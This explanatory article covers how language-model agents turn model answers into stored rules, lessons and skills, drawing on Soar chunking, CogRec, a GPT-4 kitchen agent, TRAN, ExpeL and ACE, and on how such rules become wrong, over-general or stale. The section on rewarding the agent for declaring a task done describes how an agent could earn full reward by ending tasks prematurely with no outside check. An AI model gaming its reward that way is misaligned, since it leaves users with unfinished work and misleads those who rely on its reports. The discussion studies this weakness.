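# How agents turn a language model's answers into lasting rules, and what happens when those rules are wrong or out of date

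## What does it mean for an agent to keep what a language model tells it?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program that works on a task by repeatedly observing its surroundings, choosing an action and carrying it out. The surroundings can be a kitchen, a website or a folder of source code. Many agents now leave some or all of the choosing to a large language model, a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Some agents consult the model at every step. Others consult it when they don't know what to do, and keep the answer as a rule, fact, note or small program so they don't have to query the model again. Keeping the answer can save time and money, but the agent may then act for months on a reply to a single question, in situations nobody had in mind when the model produced it.

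An agent makes a runtime query when it calls a language model during a task, instead of using knowledge that a programmer built in beforehand. *Memorix* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model produces its answer. The model works on a context window, a stretch of text that holds the instructions, the task and what has happened so far, and adds to that text until it produces an end marker. If the new text contains a request for a tool, such as a shell command, the program around the model intercepts the request, runs the tool and appends the result to the window. The model then continues.

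### Why the model does not remember its own answer

This cycle does not change the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Kirk, Wray and Laird (2023) point out in *Exploiting Language Models as a Source of Knowledge for Cognitive Agents* that in most applications language models do not adapt to the situations in which people use them. Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, describe the models as stateless, meaning that no information persists from one call to the next. In an example from the developer documentation for Kimi, a Chinese language model, a user mentions being 27 in one request, and the model has no trace of it in the next.

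Chat programs seem to remember because the software sends the whole conversation again with every message. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells developers to do this and allows them to write the model's earlier turns themselves, since the model has no record to compare them with. A trial feature stores the conversation on Anthropic's servers instead, but a thread expires five minutes after its last request, and the model learns nothing from the stored transcript.

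To use an answer again next week, an agent has to store it outside the model call. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, trace recurring reasoning errors in agents to statelessness, and define an agent's memory as an external store that sits between the frozen weights and a changing environment. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, write the agent's choice of action as a = π(o, m, Q), where o is what the agent observes, m is what it has retrieved from its memory M, Q is the task, and π is the procedure for choosing, which includes the language model. Three operations link M to the rest of the agent. Formation picks out candidates for storage from what has just happened, evolution merges them with older entries or discards them, and retrieval selects m for the current step. The agent's behaviour can therefore change when M changes,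 even if π stays the same.

### From a question to a standing rule

Suppose a household robot is unpacking groceries and picks up a box of eggs. None of its rules covers eggs, so it asks a language model where they go, and the model answers that people usually keep them in the fridge. The robot checks that the kitchen has a fridge and that it can open the door. It then puts the eggs away and stores the rule "eggs go in the fridge". A week later it unpacks another box of eggs and puts it in the fridge without asking the model.

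Kirk and colleagues divide the process into six steps: the agent identifies a gap in its knowledge, prompts the model, interprets the reply, verifies it, encodes it in memory, and then uses it while monitoring whether it works. Wray, Kirk and Laird sketched the same sequence for a hypothetical robot in *Language Models as a Knowledge Source for Cognitive Agents* (2021), before they had connected a language model to any agent. The version they later built runs on Soar, a rule-based architecture. When the agent's own rules do not settle what to do next, Soar treats this impasse as the signal to look for more knowledge. It then compiles the reasoning that resolved the impasse into a new rule, a process called chunking.

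A verifier is anything that tells an agent whether a result was right, such as a test, a database, a person or another model. The agent of Kirk and colleagues relies heavily on several. It simulates learning from a model's reply to check whether it can parse the words, match them to objects in the room and carry out the action with its body. If a reply fails, the agent tells the model what was wrong and requests another. It can also ask a person before acting. In an experiment on tidying a kitchen with 35 common objects, more than 70% of the model's replies were unusable for the robot. The researchers gave far less attention to the last step, correcting a rule after it is stored. They had met no serious problem that required it, so they had not yet studied whether rules from a language model need special care there.

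The closest real counterpart to the egg robot is the agent in *Bootstrapping Cognitive Agents with a Large Language Model* (Zhu and Simmons, 2024), which worked in simulated kitchens with GPT-4 as its adviser. At each step the agent searches its rules for one that applies. If it finds none, it asks GPT-4 for an action and a general rule behind it, which GPT-4 writes first in English and then as Python code. The agent keeps a separate list of facts, each marked true or false, and treats a missing fact as unknown rather than false. While learning to find an egg, it acquired the rule that it should search places where people commonly store the object. It didn't yet know whether eggs are commonly stored in the fridge, so it asked GPT-4, which said yes, and saved the answer. Later, when putting things away, it could use the same fact to place eggs in the fridge.

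After training in one kitchen, the agent had 27 rules. In a different kitchen, it used about 917 tokens (the word fragments in which providers measure text) on average to find an object, compared with 54,754 for an agent that asked GPT-4 about every action. It used no tokens to slice an object or clear the countertops. These counts exclude the queries made during training.

A language model samples its reply from a range of possible ones, so storing a reply also commits the agent to one of several answers the model could have produced. When Wray and colleagues gave GPT-3 the same passage about a warehouse's opening hours to complete, they obtained four different continuations and judged two of them probably incorrect. An agent that asks every time will sometimes get a wrong answer, but one that stores a reply and stops asking will keep that answer even if it is wrong. Zhu and Simmons's agent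 queries the model about a fact only while that fact is unknown, so once it stores a false answer, it doesn't ask again and loses a chance to correct the error.

Agents may also store too much. *Practical Considerations for Agentic LLM Systems* (2024) warns that a model will probably come up with something if asked whether a conversation contains anything worth keeping.

### The forms a stored item can take

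A stored item is anything an agent keeps from an answer for later use. The same publication lists three common kinds: earlier solutions to queries, summaries and insights, and tools the agent has acquired. The table divides them slightly more finely, with the egg robot as the example.

| Form | Who can read it | What triggers it | How to delete it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic rule: IF holding eggs THEN put them in the fridge | People who know the notation | Its conditions match the situation | Remove the rule |
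| Fact: "eggs are commonly stored in the fridge" = true | Anyone | A rule or a query looks it up | Remove or change the entry |
| Text lesson: "When unpacking, put eggs in the fridge" | Anyone | Software places it in the prompt, and the model follows it | Remove the text and any summaries that repeat it |
| Skill: a program that puts eggs away | Programmers | The agent selects and runs it | Remove the program and any calls to it |
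| Cached answer: the question together with its reply | Anyone | A new question matches the old one | Remove the entry or let it expire |
| Student model: a small model trained on the larger one's answers | Nobody directly; people can only test its behaviour | Any input that the agent sends to it | Retrain it or return to an earlier copy |

A kept item is a learned rule if it prescribes an action or a conclusion when certain conditions hold, whatever its form. In practice, the line between rules and other kinds of kept items is loose, as are the lines among those other kinds. For example, the robot framework in *STAR* (2025) stores whole plans that have worked and merges later corrections into them, so its entries fall somewhere between cached answers and skills.

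The forms differ most in how reliably they take effect. Sumers and colleagues give the example of a symbolic rule for a thermostat, which turns on the furnace if the temperature is below 70 degrees and the furnace is off. A program checks the conditions and applies the rule whenever they hold. A text lesson works only if it reaches the prompt and the model acts on it. Zhang and colleagues tested this with nine tasks, each of which depended on one written rule. They delivered the same rule file to coding agents in eight ways and ran each combination four times. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ignores files named AGENTS.md. When the experimenters gave the rule file that name instead of CLAUDE.md, the agent went from following three of the nine rules in all four runs to following them in none. Another task depended on an instruction that the file gave the highest priority, yet no agent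 followed it in any run.

A student model is harder to correct. It applies what it has learned to every input without a retrieval step, and *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) explains that this kind of storage means the agent doesn't have to read past experience back in as text. But nobody can delete the rule about eggs from the model. According to *Practical Assessment of Agentic Systems in Acoustics* (2026), only retraining can change knowledge that is in the weights.

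Researchers have given less thought to deletion than to storage for all these forms of memory. Sumers and colleagues observed in 2023 that research on language agents had mostly dealt with adding to memory and had neglected changing and deleting what was there. They also considered it much riskier for an agent to write new procedures than new facts or records of experience, because a new procedure can easily introduce a bug or make the agent act against its designers' intentions.

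### Three ways for "eggs go in the fridge" to be wrong

Suppose this household keeps its eggs in a bowl on the counter. The model's answer was sensible for households in general, but the stored rule was wrong for this one from the first day. The robot's check did not catch the error, because the kitchen does have a fridge and its door does open. Kirk and colleagues discuss the same difficulty with a can of beans, which could plausibly go in a cupboard or a pantry. A particular family will have a clear preference, but the model cannot work out what it is. *Challenges in Grounding Language in the Real World* (2025) concludes that an agent has to get this local knowledge by asking a person or by exploring. A model can also be mistaken about eggs in general, which likewise makes the stored rule wrong from the start.

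Suppose the family does use the fridge. The robot refrigerates the chocolate eggs at Easter, and then the two eggs that someone has set out to warm up for a cake. The rule is over-general, meaning that it applies where it should not because a needed condition is missing. Zhu and Simmons describe a rule for moving an object to a new place, under which the robot picks the object up if it is in view and the gripper is empty. The rule lacks the condition that the object has not already arrived, so the robot picks it up again from its destination. To avoid endless repetition, their agent records the states it passes through and asks GPT-4 for a different action when it detects a cycle.

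A rule can also be stricter than the task requires. The same agent learned a rule for clearing countertops that required putting each object in an empty container, so the robot looked for another empty cabinet every time. It took 7.47 steps on average, compared with 5.13 for the agent without stored rules. Both agents put everything away, so a test that measured only success would have shown no difference.

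In the remaining case, the rule was right when the robot stored it in March, but in June the family gets hens and starts keeping the eggs on the counter. The rule is now stale, meaning that something it depends on has changed but its wording has not. Luo and colleagues note that outdated knowledge often fails without any obvious sign because it still looks relevant to the question. A similar fault occurs in software when documentation fits one release of a library but not the release a project uses. Zhang and colleagues gave coding agents such documents for two libraries, and the agents did worse than with no documents at all. For Torch, a machine-learning library, the agents passed 75.6% of tasks with documents for the correct version, 71.1% with no documents, and 37.8% with documents for other versions. For Matplotlib, a plotting library, the figures were 65.9%, 58.7% and 52.7%.

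These faults may all look the same to the robot, because in each case someone takes the eggs out of the fridge and puts them elsewhere, but they need different repairs. Asking the family on the first day would have caught the rule that was wrong when stored. The family would have confirmed the rule that later went stale, so only a later check can catch it. An over-general rule is worth keeping with a condition added, because deleting it would make the robot ask the model again about every ordinary box of eggs.

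Some cases fit more than one of these categories. Wray and colleagues describe language models as limited to the data that was current when they were trained. An answer can therefore be out of date before the agent asks for it. For the agent, a rule based on such an answer counts as wrong when stored, because it never worked.

### Learning from advice before language models

Agents that ask for help and keep the answer are older than language models. Huffman and Laird (1995), in *Flexibly Instructable Agents*, built one called Instructo-Soar, which took instruction from a person in plain English. It asked for help when it reached an impasse and learned from the answers, so it needed less instruction over time. They saw relying on impasses as a weakness because an agent whose behaviour is correct but inefficient never reaches one. The robot that searched for empty cabinets three decades later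 had the same problem.

They also saw that the wording of advice is a poor guide to the rule an agent should keep. In one of their examples, an instructor who wants an office door blocked open tells the agent to pick up a red block and drop it next to the door. An agent that memorised this would look for a red block every time. But the object doesn't need to be red or a block. A useful rule would instead specify an object heavy enough to hold the door, say more than five pounds, even though the instructor never mentioned weight.

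Huffman and Laird listed the ability to cope with incorrect knowledge among the requirements for such an agent, and reported that Instructo-Soar did not meet it, because it could fill gaps in what it had learned but could not repair errors. Kirk and colleagues later extended a more recent agent of the same family to use language models. That agent was designed on the assumption that a human teacher would give it accurate instructions that it could interpret and that reflected the teacher's own preferences. They expected none of those assumptions to hold consistently for a language model's replies.

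## How does a rule-based agent turn an answer into a rule?

Instructo-Soar and the later agent of Kirk and colleagues both ran on Soar, which provides fixed mechanisms for memory, decisions and learning. People write the rules for a particular task, and the agent can add more. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) dates the system to the early 1980s. Soar can build a rule from its own reasoning, and it keeps a record of every step it used. Agents that get their rules from a language model's text have no such record of how the model reached its answer.

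### From an impasse to a result

Soar represents the current situation in working memory as a set of triples, each made up of an object's identifier, an attribute and the attribute's value. If the egg robot ran on Soar, its working memory might contain (o1 type eggs), (o1 perishable yes), (o1 box grey), (p1 type fridge), (p1 cold yes) and (p2 type cupboard).

Soar stores its long-term knowledge of how to act as production rules, which have conditions and actions. When a rule's conditions match working memory, the rule fires and carries out its actions. Many rules can fire at once, because a fixed procedure, rather than any rule, chooses what the agent does. Some rules propose operators, which are actions the agent could take. Others add preferences, for example that one operator is better than another or that the agent should reject one. The procedure uses these preferences to select a single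 operator, and further rules apply it.

Suppose the robot has a rule that proposes putting an object in any storage place it knows. When the robot is holding eggs, the rule proposes one operator for the fridge and one for the cupboard, and the robot has no preference between them. Soar treats this tie as an impasse. An impasse also occurs when no rule proposes an operator, or when the agent has selected an operator but has no rules for carrying it out.

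Soar responds by creating a substate, a separate workspace for resolving the impasse. Rules there can read everything in the original state, or superstate, but the substate has its own operators and preferences. The agent may plan ahead or search its memory, and the Soar manual also mentions asking an outside agent for advice. Suppose two rules fire in the robot's substate:

- Rule A: IF an object is perishable, THEN mark it as needing cold.
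- Rule B: IF an object needs cold, AND an operator would put that object in a cold place, THEN prefer that operator.

The mark that rule A makes exists only in the substate. Rule B's preference concerns an operator in the superstate, so it counts as a result. The preference breaks the tie, the robot selects the fridge, and Soar deletes the substate and everything in it except the result.

### How chunking chooses the conditions

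Without learning, the robot would have to repeat the same reasoning for the next box of eggs. Chunking builds a rule, called a chunk, as soon as a substate produces a result. Soar's developers leave chunking off by default.

The procedure works backwards from the result. Rule B created the preference, and it had tested three things: the operator, the cold place and the mark on the object. The operator and the cold place belong to the superstate, so they become conditions of the new rule. The mark does not, so Soar looks for the rule that made it. That was rule A, which had tested whether the object was perishable. This fact does belong to the superstate, so it becomes a condition too, and the trace is complete:

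IF an operator would put an object in a place, AND the object is perishable, AND the place is cold, THEN prefer that operator.

The next time the robot holds eggs, this rule fires immediately, so the tie doesn't arise. The rule also covers milk, because the reasoning didn't depend on the object being eggs. Its conditions leave out the grey box because the reasoning didn't depend on that either.

Chunking came from psychology. Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell (1985), in *Chunking in Soar*, describe an earlier model that used it to reproduce how people get faster at a task with practice. They gave Soar a single fixed learning mechanism that does no complex problem solving of its own, so what an agent learns depends heavily on how it solved the problem.

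The resulting rule also depends on how much detail the trace records. The Soar manual's chapter *Procedural Knowledge Learning* compares two versions of chunking on an agent that does arithmetic. Version 9.4 recorded the values that each rule had matched. It replaced the identifiers of particular objects with variables but kept every other value exactly. One of the resulting subtraction rules gives the answer 3, but only when a column has 0 above 7, the column to its left has 0 on top, and the one beyond that has 5 on top. This rule gives the correct last digit of 500 − 127 but doesn't apply to 402 − 37, which requires the same kind of borrowing.

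Soar 9.6 also records the variables and limits in the rules that fired. If one rule passes a value to another, Soar uses the same variable for that value throughout the chunk. The chunk keeps any specific value that either rule required, along with limits such as "less than 7". The new version of the subtraction rule applies whenever the top digit is smaller than the bottom one, the next column has a top digit below 1, and the column beyond that has a top digit of at least 1. It finds the answer in the agent's table of subtraction facts. The arithmetic agent learned 1,263 rules with the old method and 8 with the new one.

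The manual calls a chunk correct if, with the chunk blocked, the agent would reach an impasse, reason as it did before and arrive at the same result the chunk gives. A chunk can pass this test and still be wrong about the world. If rule A wrongly marked honey as needing cold, the chunk would send honey to the fridge, just as the original reasoning did. A chunk can also fail the test, for example when the original reasoning depended on the absence of something in the substate.

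By the same standard, Soar does not keep a chunk if the reasoning behind it involved a random choice between operators, because the agent might choose differently next time. But this check covers only Soar's own choices, so it would not detect that a language model had sampled its reply from several possible ones.

### When the answer comes from outside

If the robot has neither rule A nor rule B, it asks a language model, which answers that eggs go in the fridge. Laird explains that a Soar agent interacts with the outside world through its top state, so the reply arrives in the superstate. A rule in the substate matches the reply and creates a preference for the fridge. Chunking traces this preference back to the reply and makes the reply one of the new rule's conditions. The new rule will fire only when working memory contains a reply that recommends the fridge, so the robot has to ask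 again before it can use the rule.

For agents that learn from instruction, the manual's solution to this problem is to store the instruction in long-term memory and then recall it directly into the substate. Soar treats the recalled instruction as part of the substate, so it does not become a condition of the chunk. But this can leave the chunk with too few conditions. If the reasoning tested nothing about the object, the robot might learn to prefer the fridge for anything it picks up. The designer therefore has to write the substate's rules so that they also test the corresponding features of the real situation, such as what is in the gripper. Those tests then become conditions of the chunk.

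Chunking can store knowledge that is new to the agent, but only with the help of rules for interpreting advice. *Knowledge Level and Inductive Uses of Chunking (EBL)* (Rosenbloom, 1990) describes how chunking can add to what the agent believes instead of only speeding up its reasoning. To do this, the agent must be able to reason with statements it does not yet believe. Training examples are then essential, and the agent can learn them by rote or generalise from several.

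### CogRec: a reply becomes a Soar rule

*CogRec* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) connects Soar to the language model DeepSeek-V3 to recommend films and local businesses. Before the agent serves any users, the model writes about 500 rules from around ten prompt templates for each dataset. One prompt gives the example of recommending *Blade Runner* to a user who likes *Star Wars*.

The agent queries the model again when it reaches an impasse. In one example, a genre-based rule suggests *Dune*, a ratings-based rule suggests *The Godfather*, and the agent has no way to choose. A program turns the contents of working memory into a structured prompt that lists the user's preferences (science fiction and dystopian films), the films the user has watched, the goal, the two candidates and the reason for the impasse. The prompt also instructs the model to judge whether this user cares more about visual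 spectacle or complex narrative, choose a film and number its reasons.

A second example follows a reply all the way to a rule. The model recommends *Blade Runner 2049* because the user's history shows a preference for cyberpunk and the film is a classic of that genre. The converter turns the two reasons into two conditions, that the user prefers cyberpunk and that the film's genre is cyberpunk. The recommendation becomes the action. The stored rule is more general. In plain words, with ?g and ?i as variables, it is:

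If the state is valid and the user prefers a particular genre, the agent proposes selecting a candidate item of that genre.

An answer about one user and one cyberpunk film has become a rule for every genre. Hu and colleagues attribute this generalization to Soar's chunking, which they say compiles the parsed conditions and action into a rule. In Soar's own documentation, however, chunking works on a record of rules that fired in a substate. The CogRec paper shows the parsed reply and the finished rule, but no rule firings that connect them. It is therefore unclear whether "cyberpunk" was replaced with a variable because a record of rule firings justified it or because the converter was designed to do so.

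Taken literally, the rule also cannot break a tie, because it only adds a proposal and the agent already has several. According to the Soar manual, the agent needs a preference that favours one option, eliminates the others or makes them all equally acceptable. If two of the candidates were cyberpunk films, the rule would propose both and the agent would reach an impasse again. Hu and colleagues call the printed rule simplified, so the version that ran may have included the missing preference.

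In tests on three public datasets, CogRec had to predict which item a user would choose next. The main score, N@10, is higher when the right item is nearer the top of a list of ten. With one right item, the score is 1 if that item is first, 0.63 if it is second, 0.5 if it is third, and 0 if it is not in the list. On MovieLens-1M, a set of about a million film ratings, CogRec averaged 0.2057, compared with 0.1899 for GPT4Rec, the best competing system, and 0.1832 for asking DeepSeek-V3 directly. The right film appeared in CogRec's list of ten in 31.2% of cases, compared with 29.0% for the direct query.

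A Soar agent with hand-written rules scored only 0.0234, but it had about 20 rules and could not learn, so its score is weak evidence of what a carefully programmed Soar agent could do. Two more informative tests suggest that CogRec's advantage comes from both the rules written in advance and those learned at impasses. Performance fell drastically when the researchers replaced the 500 starting rules with five general ones. It fell to nearly the level of direct queries when they kept the starting rules but switched off chunking.

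CogRec also called the model less often as it dealt with more users, until the rate levelled off at a low value. Without chunking, the rate stayed high. This shows that stored rules replaced queries, but not that the rules were correct. An over-general rule fires more often than a correct one and can reduce the number of calls even further. The experiments did not test deliberately wrong rules or preferences that changed after the agent had learned them, so they do not show how CogRec would handle either.

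The paper also doesn't report how often the converter produces a faulty rule. *NL2GenSym* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested a related skill by asking models to write complete sets of Soar rules for 100 water-jug puzzles, in which the solver must measure out an exact amount using unmarked jugs. With no example to copy, the models solved none. With one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 55% and Qwen-Max 66%. The researchers then added reference material on Soar, ran each set of rules, and had a second prompt review the run and suggest corrections. Qwen-Max reached 91%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model than Pro, reached 86%.

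The rules that solved the puzzles varied widely in quality. A perfect solution needed about 8 decisions on average. The working rules from the single-example condition took more than 20,000, and the revised ones took 14 to 16. Removing the reviewer lowered the success rate by 23 percentage points. However, these puzzles have an exact test of success, unlike recommending a film or tidying a kitchen.

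People can also review the model's answers. In *Evaluating LLM Translation for Prompt-Enhanced ACT-R and Soar Models*, Ganeriwala, Wu and colleagues (2026) had two older versions of ChatGPT translate a simple counting program into Soar from ACT-R, another rule-based architecture. They report that four of the six translations initially had syntax errors, and that all six worked after experts corrected the model over several rounds.

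### The kitchen agent: from an action to English to Python

Zhu and Simmons borrowed the idea of an impasse from Soar for their kitchen agent but did not use chunking. They trained the agent on five families of tasks in order: exploring places, finding objects, moving them, slicing them and clearing countertops. They supplied only the family names, such as "find a/an <object>", and the program filled in an object at random.

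If no rule applied, or if the agent was stuck in a loop, it sent GPT-4 the task, a summary of the situation and a list of options. These included physical actions, such as moving to the fridge, and starting a subtask that the agent had practised earlier. The agent prompted GPT-4 to think about common strategies, assess the options, pick one and state its purpose.

A second query turned this choice into a rule in English. GPT-4 had to identify the information that led to the choice, write a rule for that situation, and then replace the parts that could be more general. A decision to look in a particular cabinet for an egg could become the general rule about common storage places, so a new object might require a new fact but no new rule.

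A third query translated the English into Python code with two parts, one to test whether the rule applied and one to return its action. Using separate queries kept each prompt to about 5,000 tokens. It also allowed corrections written in English, whether from a person or another prompt, to go through the same translation step.

The agent tried each new rule on the situation that had prompted it and confirmed that the conditions matched. This caught code that used the wrong function names, but one matching case cannot show that a rule is too narrow or too broad. To find those faults, Zhu and Simmons used a critic, another GPT-4 prompt. Once the agent could complete a task using only its rules, the critic read the rules' English descriptions and kept, changed or deleted each rule. It also summarised what counted as finishing the task, so that later tasks could use that task as a subtask. The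 critic did not reliably catch narrow rules, and the one that demanded an empty container for every object was still in use during the tests.

Those tests took place in a different kitchen. For finding and slicing, each agent had three trials with each of five objects. For clearing the countertops, each agent had three trials with five objects to put away, and the researchers scored each object separately, so every task had 15 goals. The rule-based agent could still query GPT-4 for an action when no rule applied, but it could not learn new rules. The comparison agent queried GPT-4 at every step.

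| Task | Agent | Successes | Successes without GPT-4 | Average steps | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | Asks every time | 14 of 15 | – | 15.67 | 54,754 |
| Find an object | Stored rules | 15 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 15.80 | 917 |
| Slice an object | Asks every time | 15 of 15 | – | 28.20 | 102,807 |
| Slice an object | Stored rules | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 29.13 | 0 |
| Clear the countertops | Asks every time | 15 of 15 | – | 5.13 | 18,925 |
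| Clear the countertops | Stored rules | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 7.47 | 0 |

The agent without stored rules used between 3,500 and 3,700 tokens per step on all three tasks, so longer tasks used more tokens. The agent with stored rules needed help in only three trials, all with objects that had not been in its training kitchen. If those trials account for all its tokens, each used about 4,600, which is about 1,000 more than the other agent used in a single step.

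Zhu and Simmons measured these savings in a simulator that made the task easier by telling both agents what nearby objects were and where the cupboards and fridge stood. They expected a considerable gap between these results and the performance of a physical robot.

### A reward for declaring the task done

Several of the kitchen agent's rules may apply at once, and some are better than others. The agent gives each rule a utility, a number that reflects how quickly its use has led to the end of a task. After a completed task, it updates the utility as follows:

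U_new = (N × U_old + γ^t) / (N + 1)

N is the number of times the agent has applied the rule before, t is the number of time steps between applying the rule and finishing, and γ is a discount factor, which Zhu and Simmons set to 0.95. The longer the agent takes to finish, the smaller γ^t becomes.

Suppose the agent uses a new rule and finishes two steps later. N is 0, so the utility is 0.95² = 0.9025. The second time, it takes ten steps, and 0.95¹⁰ is about 0.599, so the new utility is (1 × 0.9025 + 0.599) / 2, or about 0.751. If the third use again takes two steps, the utility rises to (2 × 0.751 + 0.9025) / 3, or about 0.801.

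The agent updates only the rules on the shortest path to the end. If it applies three rules that bring it back to where it started, and then two more that lead to the end, the first three get no credit. The agent calculates rewards for subtasks separately.

Zhu and Simmons hoped that choosing between rules by their utility would reduce the influence of GPT-4's mistakes. In their example, the task is to explore all the countertops. After the agent has done this, one rule keeps it looking in cabinets, while another, learned while exploring a sink, correctly marks the task as finished. Both rules apply, but the second has a higher utility.

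The agent chooses among rules at random, with each rule's probability proportional to e^U, where U is its utility. Since utilities lie between 0 and 1, better rules have only a modest advantage. Even if a good rule has a utility of 1 and a bad one has 0, the agent picks the good one only about 73% of the time. It can choose again at the next step, so in this example the bad rule mainly wastes time.

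A more serious weakness is that the agent receives its reward whenever it declares the task done, and no outside verifier checks that it is. The rule that makes this declaration has t = 0, so it earns the maximum reward, 0.95⁰ = 1. A rule that stops the search too early therefore earns as much as one that stops at the right moment, and the steps before a premature ending also score well because the task was short.

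Zhu and Simmons tried to prevent this by not telling GPT-4 about the rewards and instructing it to declare a task done only when it was absolutely certain. This seems to have worked in their experiments, since the agent with stored rules achieved all 45 goals by the researchers' own checks. But GPT-4 could still stop too soon. The comparison agent's only failure was to mistake a cup for the mug it was looking for and end the search. If the agent with stored rules had made that mistake during training, the update would have strengthened the rules that led to it.

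The formula also does not penalise failure. If the agent gives up on a subtask, it leaves the utilities unchanged, because the task may have been impossible in that kitchen. A rule's utility can fall when the agent takes longer to finish, but not when someone finds that the work was wrong.

### Stated reasons and traced reasons

Chunking and parsing can produce rules that look alike, but the conditions come from different sources. A chunk's conditions come from the tests that rules made while reaching a result. A parser can use only the reasons in the model's reply, so if the model leaves out something obvious, the rule will lack that condition. The over-general rule for moving objects, which Zhu and Simmons give as an example of what GPT-4 might write, could arise this way if GPT-4 did not mention that the object should not already be at its destination.

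The two methods also generalise on different grounds. Soar replaces a value with a variable when the rules in the trace would have worked with other values. The kitchen agent relies on GPT-4's judgement of which details matter. That judgement may well be correct, given GPT-4's broad knowledge of kitchens, but the agent has no earlier chain of rules to check it against, so it has to try the rule in new situations or get another opinion.

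Parsing a reply has the advantage that it can give the agent a rule for a problem it had no means of solving, whereas chunking needs rules that can already solve the problem, or at least interpret advice about it. An agent can also use both methods. Kirk and colleagues' agent interprets a model's reply and then compiles its own reasoning about the reply into rules.

Few systems have this complete combination. In *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, Fan and Lan (2026) compared older architectures with 42 recent systems, not including CogRec. They found separate examples of diagnosing failures, trying solutions in a protected workspace and learning from the outcome. But no single system linked a specific type of impasse to such a workspace, returned a defined result, and then compiled a rule containing only the conditions that result depended on.

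Even a system with all these parts could trace its reasoning back only as far as the language model's reply, because Soar has no record of how the model produced it. If the reply was "the fridge" because of an assumption that the kitchen was American, that assumption can become a condition of the rule only if the reply includes it or the agent checks for it.

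## How do agents run by a language model store lessons and skills?

CogRec and the kitchen agent act on stored rules and query a language model when no rule applies. Many other agents built since 2023 have no rule engine. Instead, the language model chooses the actions, and the software around it saves lessons and programs and includes some of them in later prompts.

Luo and colleagues sort agents' memories by how much processing they involve. An agent can keep raw records of its attempts at tasks, called episodes. It can also add a critique to an episode, or compare many episodes and keep only a general pattern. A pattern takes up far less of the prompt than the episodes would, but the agent has to find it at the right moment and apply it to a situation that differs from the ones it came from.

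### Rules drawn from mistakes

An early design, TRAN, has a model write if-then rules about its own errors. *Failures Pave the Way* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2023) tested it with GPT-3.5 on a stream of questions, with the correct answer available after each one. When GPT-3.5 answers wrongly, TRAN prompts it to explain the correct answer and rewrite the explanation as rules. TRAN then repeats the question with each new rule in the prompt and keeps only the rules that lead to the right answer. If none does, TRAN looks up similar failures and prompts GPT-3.5 for a rule based on several of them.

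One rule from a test of social bias is not to assume that someone is poor or wealthy if the text doesn't mention their finances. Before storing a rule like this, TRAN finds existing rules with a similar meaning and asks the model whether any of them duplicates or contradicts it. If one does, TRAN replaces it with the new rule. For each later question, a keyword search picks three rules to put in the prompt. Once the collection exceeds 100 rules, TRAN drops the least recently used ones.

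Keeping the newer rule makes sense if users' requirements change, which is the reason Yang and colleagues give. But the new rule may have passed only one test, on the question that produced it, so a poor rule can replace a better one. Dropping unused rules can also delete rules for rare but important situations.

On the bias test, average accuracy rose from 75.4% to 91.6%, compared with 85.3% when the model was only told to reason step by step. The gains on three text-classification tests were much smaller, between 0.4 and 2 percentage points. Limiting the collection of rules seemed to help. Without the limit, which had removed only 39 rules, accuracy on questions about disability fell from 88.2% to 83.7%.

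In another experiment, Yang and colleagues relabelled every tweet containing a hashtag as offensive. The model wrote a rule that came close to capturing this, but it covered only "controversial" hashtags. Accuracy on the relabelled tweets rose from 16.8% to just 26.5%. It exceeded 80% when the researchers supplied the correct rule, so the model could follow that rule even though it had failed to write it.

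### Insights that a model votes on

*ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) applied a similar idea to tasks with many steps, such as finding an object in a simulated house. The agent practises on training tasks and retries the ones it fails. GPT-4 then reads either a failure and a success on the same task, or several successes on different tasks, along with the current list of insights. It can add a new insight, or edit, upvote or downvote an existing one.

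One insight was that the agent should consider an item's nature and typical use when searching for it. Every insight starts with a score of 2. An edit or a vote in favour adds 1, a vote against subtracts 1, and the software deletes the insight when its score reaches 0. If GPT-4 votes for this insight once and then against it three times, its score goes from 2 to 3 and then down to 0.

These votes are based on GPT-4's reading of old episodes, not on whether the insight helped an agent that used it. The prompt also includes an instruction to vote against duplicates, so an insight can lose points for being redundant as well as for being wrong.

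When the ExpeL agent starts a new task, its prompt contains all the insights and the successful episodes most similar to the task. A comparison agent without either looked for a pan in drawers, cabinets and on countertops until it ran out of time. The ExpeL agent went straight to the stove burners, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the insight about typical use.

With GPT-3.5 choosing the actions, success rose from 40% to 59% on the household tasks and from 28% to 39% on questions that required searching Wikipedia. General insights alone helped more than concrete episodes alone on the questions (36% against 31%), but less on the household tasks (50% against 55%). With randomly selected episodes instead of similar ones, success on the household tasks was only 42.5%.

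### A playbook with numbered entries

ACE, described in *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), keeps a longer and more detailed list called a playbook. Each entry has an identifier and two counters, one for how often it helped the agent and one for how often it misled it. The same model plays three roles. The generator attempts the task and points out which entries were useful or misleading, the reflector draws lessons from the attempt, and the curator turns those lessons into new entries. Ordinary software then adds these to the playbook without changing the rest, because a model that repeatedly rewrites its whole memory can lose detail.

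If the egg robot used ACE, bullet err-00001 might contain the advice to ask where a household keeps its eggs, along with the counts "helpful=4" and "harmful=1". The version of ACE in *AgentStream* (2026), a study of agents that learn during a series of tasks, prompts the model to prefer bullets with high helpful and low harmful counts and to name any bullet that influences a decision. If the advice prevents a mistake, the helpful count should rise to 5, but only if the model correctly identifies the bullet it used.

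ACE also compares bullets by meaning to remove duplicates. Zhang and colleagues say this step doesn't need a language model, but the version tested in *Harness as a Language* (2026) uses one to merge similar bullets, with a prompt from ACE's public code, so a model still rewrites some bullets.

The main test was AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated email, file and other apps. DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 42.4% without a playbook and 56.1% when ACE built one during the test. Starting with a playbook from training tasks raised the average to 59.5%. ACE didn't need the correct answers during the test, because it could learn from signs such as whether its code ran.

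ACE had no such signs on a test of labelling terms in financial documents. It scored 76.7% when it received the correct answer after each question, but only 67.3% when it did not, worse than the 70.7% the model scored without a playbook. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method depends critically on the quality of its feedback.

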